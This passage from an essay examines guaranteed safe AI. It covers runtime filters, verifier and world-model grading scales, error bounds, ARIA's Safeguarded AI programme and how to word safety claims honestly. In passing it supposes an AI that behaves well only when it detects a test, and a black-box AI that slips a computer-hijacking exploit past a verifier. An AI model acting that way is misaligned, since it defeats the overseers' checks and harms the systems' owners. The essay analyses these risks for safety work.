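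A real robot arm also replayed recorded throws of a tomato into a bin. When the model received delayed images, the new filter rescued twice as many of the failing throws as the best of the other filters. In simulation, the new filter intervened more often and left more tasks unfinished, because the ordinary policy hadn't learned to resume after an intervention. Under some conditions, the filter based on disagreement had fewer failures, but it often stalled the robot.

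Cao and Bansal say that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. They prove only a loose limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With their simulation settings and a run of 170 steps, the theorem guarantees with at least 95% probability that this happens on at most 40% of the steps. The theorem also assumes that deployment resembles the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts intervening.

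### When detection comes too late

A runtime check can prevent harm only if the model's error shows up while there is still time to act. The car's slide on the slippery floor revealed the error before the car reached the obstacle, but at the glass door the model makes no wrong prediction until the collision.

Even an early warning may come too late to prevent a collision. Suppose the robot's only model assumes a dry floor, so it drives at 2 metres per second with 1 metre of clear space. When it brakes on a wet floor, a monitor can detect the weak deceleration within a fraction of a second. But the brakes are already fully on and the robot needs 2 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 1.4 metres per second. A planner that minimises travel time makes such collisions more likely, because it brakes as late as its model allows and leaves no room for the model to be wrong.

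Detecting a model's error after it causes a failure is still useful when one failure is tolerable. In a fleet of 500 robots that share a map, after one robot has a collision, the other 499 can avoid repeating it. But correcting the model afterwards doesn't undo a large, irreversible harm, such as the release of a dangerous chemical outdoors.

The alternative is to expose the error with a small, reversible action first. The robot can creep up to an opening it has never used, or brake gently before it relies on the brakes. Fulton and Platzer's active version does this when it chooses safe actions that distinguish between the models. This approach doesn't work for actions that have no small version or whose effects appear only much later. For those, the prediction has to be right before anyone acts on it.

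## What may be claimed under guaranteed safe AI after a failed search?

When people can't try out a small, reversible version of an action, they need another reason to trust a plan before they carry it out. Guaranteed safe AI aims to provide one by verifying the plan in a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this can support much stronger claims than testing the AI can. But if the only evidence for the world model is a test campaign that found no errors, the guarantee is subject to that campaign's limits.

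### How the framework grades a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the guarantee they produce.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that different systems are comparable |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random |
| 4 | Uses black-box fuzzing, which chooses new inputs according to the system's responses |
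| 5 | Uses white-box fuzzing, which also looks at the system's internal states |
| 6 | Uses a method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Does the same, but starts where problems seem most likely |
| 8 | Also calculates how much remains uncovered after a finite run |
| 9 | Gives a limit that the true probability of failure can't exceed, or proves that failure is impossible |
| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

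"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher on its scale of verification methods. The usual methods for falsifying a world model, such as random tests and guided searches, correspond to levels 3 to 5.

Levels 6 and 7 add a guarantee about a search that runs forever, which is little help once a search has stopped. The warehouse with 20 junctions in a row and two aisles at each has about a million routes. Random drives would eventually cover them all, but only after 15 million drives on average, which would take one robot 29 years at a minute per drive. Testing with 10,000 drives covers at most 1% of the routes.

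A level 8 method would report that figure, which is an improvement. But even if a campaign covered 99% of the routes, the planner might always choose one of the other 10,000 or so.

### A strong proof can rest on weak evidence

These levels rate the evidence that the AI meets the specification in the model, not how well the model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every relevant effect, but only in their prose definition. Their formal definition consists of a policy, a world model, a specification and a verifier, and a system qualifies if the verifier's result for that policy and model is acceptable. A robot could therefore qualify even if its map omits the glass doors in its warehouse.

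World models have a scale of their own.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
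| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The scale ranks approaches by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. A map that experts have fully audited is at level 3 even if none of them thought of glass. The level describes how a team built its model, so the team needs separate evidence that the model is right.

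If the evidence for the world model is a test campaign that found no failures, a level 9 proof about the plan rests on roughly level 4 evidence about the model. Dalrymple and colleagues don't use their verifier scale to rate evidence about world models. But they rate fuzzing low because it can miss serious failures and because its results carry over only to inputs similar to the tested ones. Both reasons apply equally to testing a world model.

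Testing the model instead of the AI still has advantages. The model may be much simpler, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays it well. An ordinary model also won't recognise a test and behave well only during it, as Dalrymple and colleagues worry an AI might.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI hope that, after the initial work, each new AI system will take much less effort to verify. This may be true of the proofs, but the team still has to test the world model again for each new planner, because it may rely on parts of the model that the old one never used.

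### Where would the error rate come from?

The link between the proof and the real world is the safety bound from Dalrymple and colleagues, (1 − *ε*)ⁿ for a plan of *n* steps and a model that errs with probability at most *ε* on each. The argument for it is short:

1. The verifier has proved that the plan is safe as long as reality follows the model.
2. Reality follows the model on the first step with probability at least 1 − *ε*.
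3. If reality has followed the model so far, it also does so on the next step with probability at least 1 − *ε*.
4. Multiplying these probabilities over *n* steps gives (1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

Step 3 requires *ε* to hold whatever has happened earlier in the plan, not just on average over steps. Suppose the model makes exactly one error in every 1,000-step plan, equally likely at any step. Each step then has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the formula gives a 37% chance of avoiding an error, but the true chance is zero. The bound 1 − *nε* is always valid, and it almost agrees with the formula when *nε* is small. At *nε* = 0.01, both give 99%.

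The table shows what a 99% guarantee requires if *ε* comes from independent one-step tests that find no errors. The last column is for a planner that is up to 100 times as likely as the falsifier to take any given step.

| Steps in the plan | Largest *ε* allowed | Clean tests if the falsifier acts like the planner | Clean tests if the ratio is up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |
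| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 3 million | 300 million |

At one step per second, 30 million tests would take a robot almost a year. The result holds only with 95% confidence, so it isn't the same as a 99% probability that the plan is safe.

There are other possible sources for *ε*:

- A learned model may come with a measured error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research showing that developers can learn models whose abstraction error, the error from simplifying the world, is measurable. But someone has to measure it in particular situations, and the planner may choose others.
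- Dalrymple and colleagues suggest inferring a probability distribution over many possible models. With more computation, the approximate answer gets closer to the exact one, and sampling can estimate how far off it still is. This measures errors in the calculation, not in the list of models. If no model on the list allows for invisible obstacles, more computation will only make the team more confident in a wrong map.
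- Verified physics could make *ε* tiny for the laws of motion. But Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone can't tell anyone whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

Testing whole plans is often better. The limit of about 0.1% from 3,000 error-free runs of the planner's normal tasks covers errors anywhere in a plan, however long the plan is, so it doesn't need the assumption in step 3.

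An error in a map also persists from one plan to the next. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the map omits a door on the main route. A single plan along that route is then 99% safe. The chance that 100 such plans are all safe is also 99%, but in the remaining 1% of cases every plan ends in a collision. If the plans failed independently, the chance that all 100 were safe would be 37%. Both cases average one collision per 100 plans, but a fleet that shares one map has all its collisions together.

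### Does it help to make the assumptions explicit?

Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One, as mentioned, is that a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. A team that tests a robot for a month and then deploys it is also assuming that the warehouse contains nothing the tests missed. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state the premises behind their risk calculations so that regulators can challenge them. For example, an inspector who reads "the map shows every obstacle the laser detected" can ask whether the laser detects glass.

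I find no such sentence to read in a black-box simulator, however.

 The reply is therefore weakest for learned models, which are also the ones that depend most on falsification.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can pose the most worrying kind of danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that in a world where this is possible, it should also be possible to build accurate world models. This is reasonable for an AI that deliberately seeks power, although its accurate model may exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can audit. But the argument doesn't cover exploitation, where a planner such as the robot that drives into the glass door is dangerous because its model is inaccurate, not because it can carry out complicated plans reliably.

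Their remaining reply is that a model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This works for uncertainty the team knows about, such as a slippery floor.

### What proofs about physical systems have covered

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that a proof applies to symbols, while safety concerns physical things. Engineers preparing the Perseverance rover's Mars landing used formal tools to check part of its navigation computer's design. The result was valuable, but it concerned the logic of the design, and nobody proved that the rover would land. Self-driving cars don't come with a proof that they won't crash either, despite their commercial importance and the heavy investment in them.

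The objection is strongest where harm depends on complicated systems such as human bodies. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal bacterial cell was a notable achievement. Predicting whether a new DNA sequence would harm people is far harder. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal but describes them as still challenging to construct.

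Supporters can reply that many useful guarantees need only a small model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which requires a list of sequences but no simulation of a human body. This makes the proof feasible, but the list might omit a dangerous sequence.

They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that models of physical systems can save lives, but a low failure rate is not a proof of safety. The critics' main claim, that strong guarantees about open physical settings are a long way off, therefore seems right to the extent that nobody has yet produced one.

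The verifier also has limits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal system can certify every valid behaviour once behaviours become complex enough. A sound verifier would therefore reject some safe plans, which would make it less useful. It would not approve unsafe ones, so this limit doesn't explain the warehouse collision.

### Must the model contain every software flaw?

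Dalrymple (davidad) had earlier proposed that AI systems help build a detailed simulation of the world, in which people would verify a powerful AI's behaviour. In a discussion of that plan, a participant asked about a very modest goal, a screen that reliably shows which program a computer is running. An AI could defeat the screen by using a software flaw that nobody else has discovered. Does the world model have to include all such flaws?

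Suppose the model predicts that every command does what its manual describes. The model is wrong wherever the software has a flaw, and fuzzing finds only some flaws. A planner that knows only the model has no particular reason to use a flaw the model omits, because the model predicts no benefit from it. But guaranteed safe AI is supposed to work for a black-box AI, which may know things that the model omits. Such an AI could propose a command that opens a photo according to the model but actually takes over the computer, and the verifier would approve it. To rule this out by testing, a falsifier would have to match the AI's knowledge as well as its search.

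A cautious world model doesn't have to list flaws. It can represent any unverified program as able to do anything when it receives an unusual input. The verifier then rejects every command that it can't show to be harmless, including those that exploit unknown flaws. The model must still mark every place where a flaw could be.

Most software is unverified, so the verifier would reject most useful commands. Verifying the software would help, but a proof about software also assumes that the hardware works as described. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. Their example is Rowhammer, an attack in which repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip changes data in neighbouring rows. The attack works despite a correct proof because the proof relies on a wrong model of the chip.

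### How ARIA's programme has changed

The most prominent attempt to build this kind of system is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. Its original thesis was that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The hope was that success would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

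In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the programme had changed direction. The latest four or five frontier models had each been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop would soon arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled a competition for a specialised machine-learning team shortly before applications closed, and broadened its work on tools for mathematical modelling and proof. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

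Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, its revised thesis from May 2026, that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to the tools and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and runs until the end of 2027.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a program's rules are already written down, and running it in isolation gives an accurate reference. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme, HACMS, whose verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Extending the work to power grids or factories, a later aim of the thesis, brings back the problem of omitted facts.

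In the new thesis, this problem would remain in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the proving, trust will depend increasingly on these, and people will need to audit them carefully. The planned tools would help by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, as a falsifier does. They would also check during operation whether observations still fit the model, as an extra layer of defence.

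Ammann also points out that a regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it describes the system in question. The same applies to the result of a clean campaign, which tests one version of a model with one version of a planner.

### What a clean campaign licenses

A team can report its proof separately from its evidence about the model. For the warehouse, the team might prove that every approved plan keeps the robot at least half a metre from all obstacles on version 7 of the map. Its evidence about the map might come from running the planner's own tasks and from a guided search.

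| | Planner's own tasks | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Version 2.1 of the planner plans ordinary deliveries, and the robot drives each plan once | An optimiser looks for the largest mismatch |
| Budget | 3,000 plans, with 9,000 candidates for each | 10,000 drives |
| Allowed inputs | Deliveries drawn at random from May's orders | Any ground-floor route at up to 2 metres per second |
| Reference | The real building, with cameras on the ceiling | A simulator built from the architect's drawings |
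| Predictions checked | Position and distance to the nearest obstacle, each to within 5 centimetres | The same |
| Result | No errors, on the first attempt | No errors |
| Detection power | 95% for errors that affect one plan in 1,000 | Caught 54 of 60 planted errors, so between about 79% and 96% for errors of those kinds |
| Applies to | Version 2.1 with version 7 of the map, on deliveries like May's | Version 7 of the map, within the allowed inputs |

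The team has to check distances as well as positions because the specification depends on both. If an unmapped sheet of glass stands 10 centimetres to one side of a route, the robot will end up where the map predicts but will have broken the half-metre rule on the way.

With this evidence, the team could say: "With 95% confidence, map errors larger than 5 centimetres affect fewer than one in 1,000 plans that version 2.1 makes for deliveries like those in May. A guided search in a simulator also found no errors. We have not tested wet floors, crowded aisles or the upper floor."

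A team would be overclaiming if it wrote, "Extensive adversarial testing found no errors in the world model, and formal verification guarantees that the robot is safe." Each half may describe something that happened, but readers will take the whole to mean much more. "Extensive" replaces the search budget and detection power. "The world model" suggests that the search covered all of it. "Guarantees" applies only to the robot as represented in the world model, and the sentence omits which planner the team tested.

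The more modest claim may still not be good enough. If 500 robots each make 100 deliveries a day, a rate of one in 1,000 allows about 18,000 plans with a large map error each year. Many of these errors would be harmless, but the team would have to show that. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how often harm of a given size is acceptable. The team should compare its figure with that limit rather than describe the figure as safe in itself.

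### What should void the claim

The statement should say in advance which events end it:

- If anyone repairs, retrains or replaces the map, both results lapse. According to *Towards Safe World Models*, errors in a world model can persist through updates, so an update isn't evidence that the old problems have gone.
- If the planner gets a new version, more candidates, new tools or a new source of information, the result for its own tasks lapses. The guided search still describes the map, but it may no longer cover what the planner does.
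- If the tasks or the building change, for instance because the robot starts to serve the upper floor, the result for the planner's tasks lapses, and the team has to check the simulator again.
- If someone finds a fault in the cameras or the simulator, every result that relied on it lapses.
- If a different search finds an error within the allowed inputs, the claim that the map had no known errors lapses. The team should add that error to the planted ones and measure the detection power again.

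A failure during operation needs more thought, because the claim allows for some failures. One failure in 5,000 deliveries is compatible with a rate below one in 1,000, but a failure in the first 20 is unlikely, since under the claim its chance is at most 2%. In either case, the team will want to correct the map, and the claim will no longer apply once they do.

An expiry date deals with changes that nobody notices. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period makes the proof easier but doesn't reduce the total risk by itself. With *ε* at one in 1,000, ten periods of 100 steps have the same 37% bound as a single run of 1,000 steps. Reducing the risk depends on what the team does between periods, so each renewal should require new tests of the map, not just another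 run of the verifier.
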